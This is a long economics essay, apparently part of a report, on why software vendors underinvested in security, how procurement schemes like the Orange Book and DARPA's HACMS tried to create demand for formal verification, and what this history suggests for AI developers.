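Software companies could sell insecure products for decades partly because of buyers' ignorance. Anderson gave a more general reason in 2001, which is that trouble is likely whenever the party that could protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails. The historical step in the argument for a mandate depends on this idea, because the harm from AI developers' failures may also fall on other people.

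Cash machines provided some of the best evidence. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. These countries differ in other ways too, but the pattern is what Anderson's idea predicts. The pattern also means that a company's security budget is a poor guide to how secure it is.

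### Costs that fell on other people

Software markets often reward whoever ships first. An operating system with many users attracts people who write applications for it, and the applications attract more users. Economists call this a network effect. A small early lead can grow into dominance, and customers who have bought compatible programs find it expensive to switch. Anderson argues that under these conditions it is rational for vendors to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

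Security could also drive away the application developers a new operating system needed, because it made their work harder. Microsoft shipped Windows 95 with little protection. Windows NT had access controls, but they were largely irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges. Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that once a company has won the market, it adds security, sometimes more than customers need, and designs it to make it harder for them to leave.

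Vendors also left much of the security work to users, who had to configure protections, install fixes and clean up infected machines. Suppose a precaution would cost the vendor $5 million and save ten million users five minutes each. At $20 an hour, the time saved is worth almost $17 million. But the vendor gains nothing from saving it unless users would pay more or might otherwise leave. Anderson cites an estimate by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko that the support costs Microsoft left to its users greatly exceeded the company's revenue.

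Customers could rarely recover their losses in court, because software licences usually disclaim responsibility for defects and limit damages to the price of the product. In 1993 a bug in a program from Timberline Software caused an American builder, M.A. Mortenson, to submit a bid that was $1.95 million too low. The Supreme Court of Washington State enforced the licence in 2000, so Mortenson could recover no more than the licence fee. The same clauses cover security flaws, though this bug was not one. They leave the vendor with little to lose except future sales. Such limits are partly defensible, because a vendor that had to pay for every consequence of a cheap program would charge much more for it, and a builder can check its own bid.

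Computer owners also neglected security because much of the harm from a hijacked machine fell on other people. In 2000, attackers hijacked large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers using their computers against Amazon or Microsoft. The problem continued in 2016, when the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. Its operators used them in an attack that made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people. The devices generally kept working, so their owners had no reason to complain to the manufacturer.

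Cybercrime can cost third parties far more than it earns the criminals. *Security Economics* (Anderson 2012) gives the example of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. Rustock earned its operators about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion. Its share of that cost was roughly $100 for every dollar it earned. Anderson concluded that only a small fraction of security spending did much good, and that governments should spend more on arresting the few gangs responsible.

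Free software has a related problem, because everyone benefits from a safer version but only a few people do the work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* makes this point about verifying widely used programs such as OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. When researchers discovered the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, a large share of the world's websites relied on it, yet the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies could have paid earlier, but each could hope that somebody else would. After the discovery, they pledged millions of dollars to OpenSSL and similar projects.

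### What a breach costs the company

A company that loses its customers' data may face fines, lawsuits and lost sales. Economists estimate the total cost with event studies, which compare the company's share price in the days around the announcement of the breach with the price expected from the wider market's movements.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, examined attacks on public companies between 2005 and 2014. Over three days the average victim lost 0.76 percent of its value, or $439 million. When the attackers took personal financial information, such as card details or social security numbers, the loss was 1.12 percent, or $607 million. Other attacks had no significant effect.

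Even these modest averages may be less certain than they look. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, found an average loss of 0.89 percent in data from 2012 to 2022. But incidents make share prices more volatile, and the victims' shares tend to move together. After correcting for both, the researchers could no longer distinguish the average loss from zero. They could still do so for data breaches, where the average loss was 1.3 percent, and for incidents at health companies, where it was 5.2 percent.

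Losses may grow over time. In *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value*, Mishra (2026) examines 176 incidents that each affected at least 10,000 people. After about a year, the companies' shares trailed the market by 4.9 percent. The study comes from ISS, which sells cyber-risk scores, and many other things can affect a share price over a year. Kamiya and colleagues found that companies whose shares had already performed poorly were more likely to suffer an attack, so part of the gap might have appeared without the attacks.

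These penalties are not obviously too small. The retailer Target lost data on almost 70 million customers in 2013. Its shares fell by 2.2 percent on the day of the announcement, a loss of $890 million, or about $13 per customer. Its direct expenses were $292 million, or about $4 per customer. Whether that was enough depends on how much the customers and their banks lost, which a share price does not measure. Investors can punish a company severely even when most of the victims are not its customers. Equifax, which compiles credit records on people who mostly never chose to deal with it, lost almost a quarter of its market value in the two months after announcing its 2017 breach.

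Investors also seem to distinguish bad luck from neglect. In the 2018 study, the loss was about 6 percentage points larger at companies whose boards showed no sign of monitoring risk. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) reports that when attackers take personal financial information, shareholders lose much more than the attack's direct costs. Companies then strengthen their risk management and give executives less incentive to take risks.

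But a penalty of this size justifies only limited spending on security. A company that would lose $607 million in a breach should spend at most about $30 million a year to cut the yearly chance of a breach from 10 to 5 percent.

### How much security is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this kind of calculation into a general model. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one, and let v be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. The expected loss is then vL. Spending z reduces the chance of success to S(z, v). The company chooses z to maximise

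[v − S(z, v)]L − z,

which is the reduction in its expected loss minus the cost of achieving it. Like the AI developer choosing its safety spending, it should stop when one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−S_z(z, v)·L = 1,

where S_z is the rate at which the chance of a breach changes with spending.

To get a definite answer, Gordon and Loeb assumed that S belongs to one of two families:

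- S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α greater than 0 and β at least 1
- S = v^(αz + 1), with α greater than 0

Larger values of α and β mean that each dollar buys more security. The second family is simpler to solve. Let k stand for −α·ln v, which is positive because v is less than 1. Then S = v·e^(−kz), and the rule for when to stop becomes

kvL·e^(−kz) = 1, so z = ln(kvL)/k.

Dividing by vL gives spending as a share of the expected loss:

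z/(vL) = ln(x)/x, where x = kvL.

The expression ln(x)/x reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 37 percent, when x equals e, about 2.718. The company should therefore never spend more than 37 percent of its expected loss, and if x is 1 or less it should spend nothing. For the first family, the largest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25 percent when β is 1 and approaches 37 percent as β grows.

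Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers are certain to try to break into a retailer this year and have a 20 percent chance of success. A breach would cost the retailer $20 million, so its expected loss is $4 million. The chance of a breach follows the first family, with β equal to 1 and α set so that the first $1 million of spending halves the chance. A breach would also cost other people $60 million.

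| Security spending | Chance of a breach | Retailer's spending plus expected loss | Everyone's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20% | $4.0 million | $16.0 million |
| $1 million | 10% | $3.0 million | $9.0 million |
| $2 million | 6.7% | $3.3 million | $7.3 million |
| $3 million | 5% | $4.0 million | $7.0 million |
| $4 million | 4% | $4.8 million | $7.2 million |

The retailer does best by spending $1 million, a quarter of its expected loss. A second million would save it only about $670,000. If nobody else stood to lose anything, $1 million would also be the right amount for society, even though the retailer would still have a one-in-ten chance of a breach every year.

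In 2015, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to include outsiders' losses. They found that these losses raise the socially best level of spending by at most 37 percent of the expected harm to outsiders. In the example, the outsiders' expected loss is $12 million, which raises the best level of spending from $1 million to $3 million. The retailer still spends $1 million, as it would if outsiders lost nothing, so it now underinvests by $2 million. Low spending and frequent breaches therefore don't prove underinvestment without an estimate of the harm to other people.

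Real budgets are hard to judge for the same reason. Maréchal and colleagues cite Sasha Romanosky's analysis of more than 12,000 incidents, in which the median incident cost $170,000, close to a typical company's yearly security budget. Most companies may therefore be sensible to spend modestly. But the average cost was $6 million, because a few incidents cost far more than the rest.

The 37 percent ceiling also assumes that companies can buy security a little at a time. A proof may be worth much more than 37 percent of the expected loss. If a proof removed the retailer's risk entirely, the retailer should buy it at any price below $3 million, or 75 percent of its expected loss, because that is the lowest total of security spending and expected losses it can achieve without the proof. The proof would be worth up to $7 million to society, so the retailer's refusal to buy it at a price between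 $3 million and $7 million would be a market failure.

### The record number of flaws in 2026

If companies had neglected security, cheaper searches of their products should uncover many old flaws, and AI has made searching cheaper. The usual measure of discovered flaws is the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total passed that mark in November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts: 100,222 by November 13 from the security company VulnCheck, and 97,664 the next morning from the website CVE.ICU, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searching. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks attacks, points out that the count has also risen because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

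Attackers use very few software flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4 percent and says it has remained stable. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. Before June, Microsoft had averaged about 100 flaws a month. A company gains little from fixing a flaw that nobody will use, so leaving many unfixed was not necessarily a mistake. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

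A stable share also means a growing number of attacks. If 1.4 percent of all recorded flaws were exploited in both years, the number of exploited flaws would have risen from about 670 in 2025 to 1,400 in 2026. Other counts rose less. Hinton reports a 37 percent increase in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a two-thirds increase in the monthly rate. Google's researchers also found that attackers were getting better at using AI to study new fixes and exploit the flaws they reveal. Customers who are slow to install a fix are then in more danger after its release than before.

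Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Maintainers need time to act on a report, so this doesn't prove neglect. But while Microsoft can pay engineers to prepare more than a thousand fixes in a month, many open-source projects are maintained by volunteers, for whom easier discovery mainly means more unpaid work.

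Searching for flaws used to be a poor investment even for a rich company. In an example from Anderson's 2001 paper, a program has a million bugs. If the defenders find 100,000 in a year and an attacker finds one, the defenders have only a 10 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. Cisco's security researchers, whose figures Hinton reports, expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If AI can find nearly all the bugs, and somebody fixes them, searching will protect far better than it did in 2001.

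### Improvements that no law required

Some of the largest improvements in software security were voluntary. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms infected hundreds of thousands of computers running Microsoft software, and the research firm Gartner advised affected businesses to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. Windows developers stopped most new work for about two months to look for flaws, at a cost of roughly $100 million. Microsoft then issued fewer than half as many serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first year as it had for Windows 2000.

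Microsoft's licences protected it from most lawsuits, but it could still lose business customers, many of whom had alternatives for their servers. Microsoft improved security only after it had won the market for desktop operating systems, which fits Anderson and Moore's account. The improvement is only partly reassuring, because customers had to put up with years of insecure products first.

Google's Chrome browser is harder to reconcile with that account. It was a newcomer in 2008, yet its first version had a sandbox, which confines the code that displays web pages so that an attacker who takes it over cannot easily reach the rest of the computer. Google's engineers and their academic collaborators estimated that the design would contain about 70 percent of the most serious browser flaws. The sandbox required little from the people who built websites, so Google could compete on security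 without driving them away. Most of the direct losses from a hijacked browser fall on its user. Google had a less direct interest in preventing them, because it wanted people to switch browsers and it earns advertising revenue when they feel safe enough to use the web.

Google set out to prevent a whole class of flaws in Android called memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. These bugs account for about 70 percent of security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. Google began writing new Android code in languages that prevent most of them, including Rust, and left most of the old code in place. Their share of Android's vulnerabilities fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and in November 2025 Google reported that it had dropped below 20 percent for the first time. Google estimated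 that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many of these vulnerabilities per line as its older C and C++ code.

This benefits Google as well as phone owners. Its developers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and code review for Rust took 25 percent less time. Google would therefore have had a reason to switch even if it did not care about its users' losses. These results also weaken the assumption that better security must slow a company down.

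Of the three improvements, Microsoft's most clearly followed losses the company itself faced, while Google's two relied on other private benefits. Anderson and Moore note that companies also adopted SSH, which protects remote logins, and IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, because each benefited immediately from using them internally. More secure versions of the internet's addressing and routing systems struggled because early adopters gained little until many others joined. Factory passwords on cheap devices, which mostly endangered strangers, remained common enough that Britain banned them from 2024.

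### From software to AI

AI developers face several of the same incentives as software vendors. They compete to release products quickly, their customers struggle to judge safety claims, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Network effects seem weaker so far because businesses can change models, even if it takes longer than they expect. The history of software security therefore supports the prediction that AI developers will neglect some harms to outsiders, but gives much less reason to expect them to neglect failures that drive away customers or take up engineering time.

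Thousands of companies and volunteers write software, but only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI models. Anderson and Moore distinguish problems in which safety depends on everyone's total effort from those in which it depends on the weakest link. A catastrophe that any one developer could cause is a weakest-link problem, and it becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Having few developers therefore lowers the risk and makes them all easier to monitor, but one developer still cannot reduce the total risk much by itself. If five developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and one cuts its own chance to 0.1 percent, the total risk falls only from 4.9 to 4.0 percent.

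Most customers also use advanced AI over the internet, on computers that the developer controls. The developer can fix a fault for everyone without waiting for millions of people to install an update. It can also monitor for misuse and record failures, which makes it harder to leave the whole problem to users. But a single mistake can affect every customer at once. Models that anyone can download are closer to traditional software, and worse in one respect, because the developer cannot force people to replace a dangerous version.

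Software companies could usually learn from their failures. Microsoft changed course after the worms, large companies paid for OpenSSL after Heartbleed, and boards tightened their oversight after breaches. An irreversible AI catastrophe would allow no such correction, so a developer would have to pay for prevention beforehand. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model because they thought decision-makers would pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk of such losses. The model's 37 percent ceiling therefore does not apply to a developer's spending on preventing an AI catastrophe.

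## Government and business purchasing as a source of demand

A large customer can give developers a reason to verify their programs even without a law that binds the whole market. It can pay extra for a proof, write the specification and hire experts to check the result, so it needs to trust the seller much less than an ordinary buyer does. A big order also spreads the cost of the proof over many copies, because the developer has to prove the program only once.

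Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof costs $30 million and the product will sell for five years before something newer replaces it. Each of 100 government agencies would pay an extra $100,000 a year for the verified version. Over the five years, the proof is worth only $500,000 to any one agency, but together they would pay $50 million. If 40 of the agencies change their minds and buy something unverified, the developer only breaks even. If the government also spends the first two years checking the product before anyone may buy it, the developer collects $18 million and loses $12 million, so a sensible developer that expects this will not start the proof.

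O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* observes that standards become important very quickly when the government both writes them and is one of the largest customers for products that meet them. From 1983, the US Defense Department tried to use both roles to create a market for computers with verified designs.

### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s, the American military wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force's transport command, for example, occasionally flew classified missions and wanted to plan them on a mainframe that people without clearance also used. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), government experts thought no existing system could do this safely. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of such systems cost $100 million a year.

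The panel assumed that the government would fund the research and then invite bids for a system built to its specification. In the late 1970s the Defense Department instead chose to publish criteria, let computer companies design their own products to meet them, and evaluate the results itself.

Customers needed these evaluations because they could not judge the products on their own. They could easily see whether a system had labels such as "Secret", but not whether it had a covert channel, a hidden way to leak information. For instance, a program handling secret data might repeatedly fill and empty part of a disk while a program with no clearance watched the free space and read the changes as a code.

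The department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in 1983 and reissued them in 1985. The criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, graded products from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. Lipner's count of completed evaluations shows that few products reached the higher classes.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
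| C2 | Controls on individual users, with a record of what they do | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A design based on a formal security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the policy | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification that the design follows the policy | 4 |

Only 4 of the 76 evaluations were at A1, and even those products had no proofs about their code. Early drafts included a class A2 for verified code, but the final version left it as a future possibility. In the 1980s, specialists could verify only about two to six lines of code per working day, and the core of a secure operating system had tens of thousands of lines.

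Experts disagreed about whether a proof of the design alone was worth having. Robert Boyer and J Moore, pioneers of automated theorem proving, objected in 1985 that nobody should trust a program until someone has shown that it follows the verified design. Peter Neumann, who worked on an early attempt at a provably secure operating system, thought checking the design first would find the most important flaws, because proofs about code were useless if the specification was wrong.

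### Why Digital cancelled its security kernel

The VAX security kernel shows that a company aiming for A1 risked spending years on a product it would never sell. Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest computer makers of the time, designed the kernel to run several operating systems on a single VAX computer and separate data at different levels of secrecy. It began planning the kernel in 1981, had a working prototype by 1984 and started full customer trials in late 1989. The trials went well and the developers were confident of an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

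Lipner attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market. He was the manager who made the decision, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers. But the product had serious commercial weaknesses. The computers it ran on were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest models. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, then becoming the standard way to connect computers, and potential customers complained. Many customers were also replacing large shared computers with individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but did not expect to recover the cost.

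The government had shrunk the market. Its export controls made it hard to sell the most secure operating systems even to close NATO allies. Agencies would ask for strong security when they invited bids, then waive or weaken the requirement and buy something cheaper and more modern. Evaluation could take years. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years. By the time a verified product went on sale, ordinary products had often overtaken it. That kept sales low and prices high, which gave agencies another reason to ask for a waiver.

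Honeywell's SCOMP system earned the first A1 rating, but the company sold fewer than 30 copies of it and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3. The company aimed for B3 and did no further formal work.

Disputes over the rules made the investment riskier still. Lipner reports that an early draft had given IBM's security product RACF as an example of C2, but RACF received only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the product down too much. Other companies argued with evaluators about what basic terms such as "named objects" meant. Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation at those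 levels. Companies hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own developers did not use.

### A specification that few customers wanted

Weak demand may also have been a reasonable response to the product. The higher classes required controls that stop secret information from reaching people without clearance. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records, and few businesses sorted their staff and documents into military levels of secrecy. Lipner writes that it was clear by 1990 that commercial customers did not require these controls and would not use them.

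The controls caused problems for the military too. In an experiment with a military message system, the Naval Research Laboratory found that the standard security model was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions undermined the guarantee. In 1985 John McLean of the laboratory argued that a system could satisfy the model's basic theorem even if it responded to every request by reclassifying all its data at the lowest level. Experts dispute whether this example refutes the model, but McLean's system resembles the banking program that satisfied its specification by emptying every account.

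The Orange Book had more success at the lower levels. In 1987 the government required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most large vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, and agencies could hardly buy a commercial one without a C2 rating. Completed evaluations across all classes rose from three in 1989 to a peak of 17 in 1994. C2 mostly required features that vendors could add to products they already sold, so compliance cost far less than a new verified design. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway.

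His overall verdict is negative, mainly because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, about a later security project, reaches the same conclusion about the government market. It adds that the National Security Agency offered a highly secure encryption card to protect commercial computers, but the card could not compete on cost and convenience.

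### The Common Criteria

Other countries set up their own schemes, so vendors had to pay for several evaluations of the same product. In the late 1990s the Common Criteria replaced the American and European rules with one international system. By 2015, according to Lipner, 17 countries carried out evaluations and another nine accepted the results. Vendors could therefore spread the fixed cost of an evaluation over a larger market.

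The Common Criteria also separated a product's security features from the evidence that they work. Under the Orange Book, a simple device with a thorough proof could not earn A1 unless it also had the features of a military operating system. The new scheme had seven levels of assurance, with formal verification of the design at the top. However, countries generally recognised one another's certificates only up to level 4, and in 2014 they lowered the limit to level 2 for most products. A vendor that paid for a formal proof therefore could not count on other countries recognising it.

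Makers of secure chips for passports and bank cards are a partial exception. Some have had chips certified at level 6, which requires a formal model of the security policy. The chips are small, sell in enormous numbers and go to governments and banks that lose money or credibility if criminals forge the passports or cards. These conditions make the cost much easier to recover than it was for Digital.

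The evaluations of ordinary software disappointed the governments that ran them. Lipner reports that evaluated products did no better under attack than others, and that member governments eventually saw no benefit in reviewing extensive design documents. In 2014 the American scheme declared that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and replaced them with narrow tests of particular features. This history shows that a government can require expensive assurance for decades before discovering that it does not work. It provides little evidence about the value of proofs, because the evaluations were mostly document review and testing.

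### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, got much better technical results from its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that professional hackers were first given six weeks with a small commercial quadcopter and several other vehicles, and found serious flaws in all of them. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

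Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, using new programming languages that rule out common memory errors. They proved three properties of the system:

- It is memory-safe, so attacks that depend on reading or overwriting the wrong part of memory fail.
- It discards any message that is malformed or does not come from an authorised sender.
- Any valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually gets a response from the motor controller.

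The hackers had another six weeks and all the source code and design documents, but failed to break in. Both the proofs and the tests assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers could not touch the aircraft, and neither covered radio jamming.

In the second phase, the team protected Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. They divided the software on one of its computers into sections and used the verified seL4 kernel to keep them apart. Fisher and colleagues report that the hackers could not break in from outside in six weeks. The hackers then received full control of one section, which ran unverified camera software, but could not escape from it or disrupt the flight. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme, the agency repeated the attack with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

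The test was a good model for protecting old systems because the team had to prove only that the camera software could not interfere with anything else, not that it was safe. Even this relied on years of earlier work on seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, improving the tools took nine, and proving the code correct took another 11. The proof work covered roughly four lines per person per working day, similar to the rate in the 1980s, although the properties proved then were different.

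### Whether purchases followed

The programme's managers hoped that military agencies would start to demand proofs of correctness in their contracts. Companies would then develop the necessary skills and use them for civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers.

Some further work followed HACMS. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reports that in 2017 DARPA hired Rockwell Collins, one of the HACMS contractors, to apply the technology to Navy programmes. DARPA has also applied it to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a page from the research group that developed seL4, records that in 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as its most impactful programme from ten years earlier. But much of this later work depended on DARPA, which pays for research, while the armed services buy the equipment.

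Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*, call the successes of the past decade small-scale and "largely unharnessed by the services". Mills is the Army's adviser to DARPA's director. Kathleen Fisher, by then head of a DARPA office, made the same complaint in June 2025. She compared military software to a house with its doors and windows open, whose owners know how to lock them but are "choosing not to use that technology" (*US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

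The armed services would themselves suffer if an enemy took over their aircraft, so harm to outsiders does not explain this choice. One possible reason is that the manager of a weapons programme pays for a proof from this year's budget, but the proof may not stop an attack until years later, when somebody else is in command. Another is that the services do not know whether the proof is worth its price. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, says formal methods save money overall because they nearly eliminate debugging, but the armed services did not yet have good figures for their own systems.

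DARPA is now trying to supply those figures. Its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months, which DARPA and the services will fund jointly, to measure the cost, time and expertise needed and the security gained. One project applies the tools to past versions of the software for the MQ-9 Reaper drone. DARPA also plans to give toolmakers seed money to work with defence contractors. Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 percent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. If that is roughly right, the services have been passing up a large benefit. But the estimate comes from the agency that promotes the technology, and the projects are partly meant to test such claims.

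### What public buyers ask of AI suppliers

Government rules for buying AI mostly require documents, tests and human oversight. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits or the control of critical infrastructure, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. A senior official can waive these requirements in writing, and the rules do not cover national security systems. A December 2025 memorandum requires agencies that buy large language models to obtain documents such as the supplier's acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results.

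In Britain, a procurement notice and an official AI guide, both from February 2025, encourage departments to ask bidders how they use AI and to plan for testing and monitoring. The European Union offers its public bodies optional model contract clauses, updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to manage risks, keep records, provide technical documentation and meet agreed standards of accuracy and robustness.

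None of these documents requires a formal proof. A supplier could offer one as evidence of robustness, but would not necessarily win the contract or even avoid the other paperwork. DARPA does fund research into AI assurance, including SAFRON, a programme to find ways to make robots controlled by general AI models behave as soldiers direct. This work is still at the research stage, and the armed services cannot yet order systems with this kind of assurance.

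The Pentagon has meanwhile prioritised speed. In a January 2026 memorandum, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to be able to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. A developer could meet the deadline by finishing its proof before release, but if the proof takes six months and a rival releases a better model in the meantime, the Pentagon's rule favours the rival.

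Even a government that wanted proofs would have limited power over the leading developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would have been about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that it can also scare away a supplier's other customers, but the Pentagon used that power to oppose limits on the model. Governments have more influence over smaller suppliers and over products that only governments buy in quantity, such as drones.

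### What businesses ask for

Businesses commonly send an AI supplier a long questionnaire about how it stores data, controls access and responds to incidents. Many also ask for a SOC 2 audit report, in which an accounting firm examines whether the supplier's security controls are well designed and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over a period of months.

Some buyers ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks that the company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has an orderly process for dealing with AI risks, but not that any particular model is safe, so two companies could both hold it even if one sold a much more dangerous product.

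Insurers can demand evidence that a customer would not think to request. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which gives businesses a reason to look for separate cover. AIUC, an American start-up, combines such cover with its own standard and audits, including tests in which experts try to make the AI misbehave. An insurer could charge less for a system with a proof, but it would first need to know how much the proof reduces claims, which is hard to learn for rare disasters.

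Proofs might gain a role in this system by making it cheaper. In Peisert (2023), *On Software Infrastructure*, Amazon's engineers argue that customers and auditors could recheck a machine-checked proof of a security control, which would reduce the cost of certification and get products to market sooner. If so, customers could prefer the proof without valuing safety more than they do now. For example, a supplier that spent $2 million a year on audits and questionnaires could pay up to that amount for a proof that replaced them. However, Peisert notes that Amazon and Microsoft have not published the financial details of their verification work, and calls for a large public study of costs.

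### Conditions for a lasting market

Purchasing could sustain verified AI if buyers committed to buying it before developers paid for the proofs. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation similarly set aside $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines that met a specification and that poor countries wanted, so companies knew the money would be there if they succeeded. In the example of the 100 agencies, a binding order for at least 60 percent of the expected sales would cover the cost of the proof, but a policy that officials can waive would not.

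The value of such a commitment depends on its specification. The Orange Book specified what the military was thought to need, on the assumption that businesses would want the same thing. A safer approach is to begin with properties that several kinds of customer already value. For example, a hospital, a bank and an army could all use proof that an AI agent cannot reach accounts outside an approved list. Buyers would also need to test the specification in practice before committing large sums to it, and revise it if a product met it without being useful.

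Evaluation also has to keep up with product updates. Machine-checked proofs are easier to keep current than the old reviews, because a computer can quickly recheck a proof after each update, although somebody still has to repair the proof if the update breaks it. Human evaluators could then concentrate on whether the specification and its assumptions fit the way the customer uses the system. Buyers would lose most of this benefit if they still demanded all the old documents as well.

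Even a well-designed purchase mainly protects the buyer. A government, which is supposed to act for the public, can also choose to pay to protect other people. In 2024 the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers gained little from the screening, which was meant to protect everyone else. But the rule left suppliers that did not screen free to sell to anyone without federal funding, including people who wanted DNA for a weapon. In May 2025, about when the rule was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

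A proof that an AI agent stays within its approved accounts is therefore a better candidate for this kind of support than a proof that a general model cannot help somebody make a weapon, which is a poor one. Even if developers could produce the weapons proof, the most dangerous customers could buy a different model.

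## Where companies adopted formal verification without being told to

Some companies have paid for formal verification even though no law required it and no government had promised to buy the result. Chip makers began in the 1990s, and cloud companies and blockchain projects followed. These cases refute the claim that there is no market for verification and suggest which proofs companies will pay for.

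### Intel's division bug

In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Intel at first replaced the chip only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After weeks of criticism, it offered a new chip to any owner who asked (Intel 1994). In its 1994 annual report, Intel reported a pre-tax cost of $475 million for replacing and writing off the chips. Under the original policy, Intel would probably have paid much less and left more of the loss with its customers.

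Harrison's *Floating-point verification* gives three reasons why formal verification became common in hardware but remained rare in software. Intel could not send out a fix for a flaw in the chip itself. Engineers also design chips in more clearly separated parts than software, and computers can find more of the proofs for hardware automatically.

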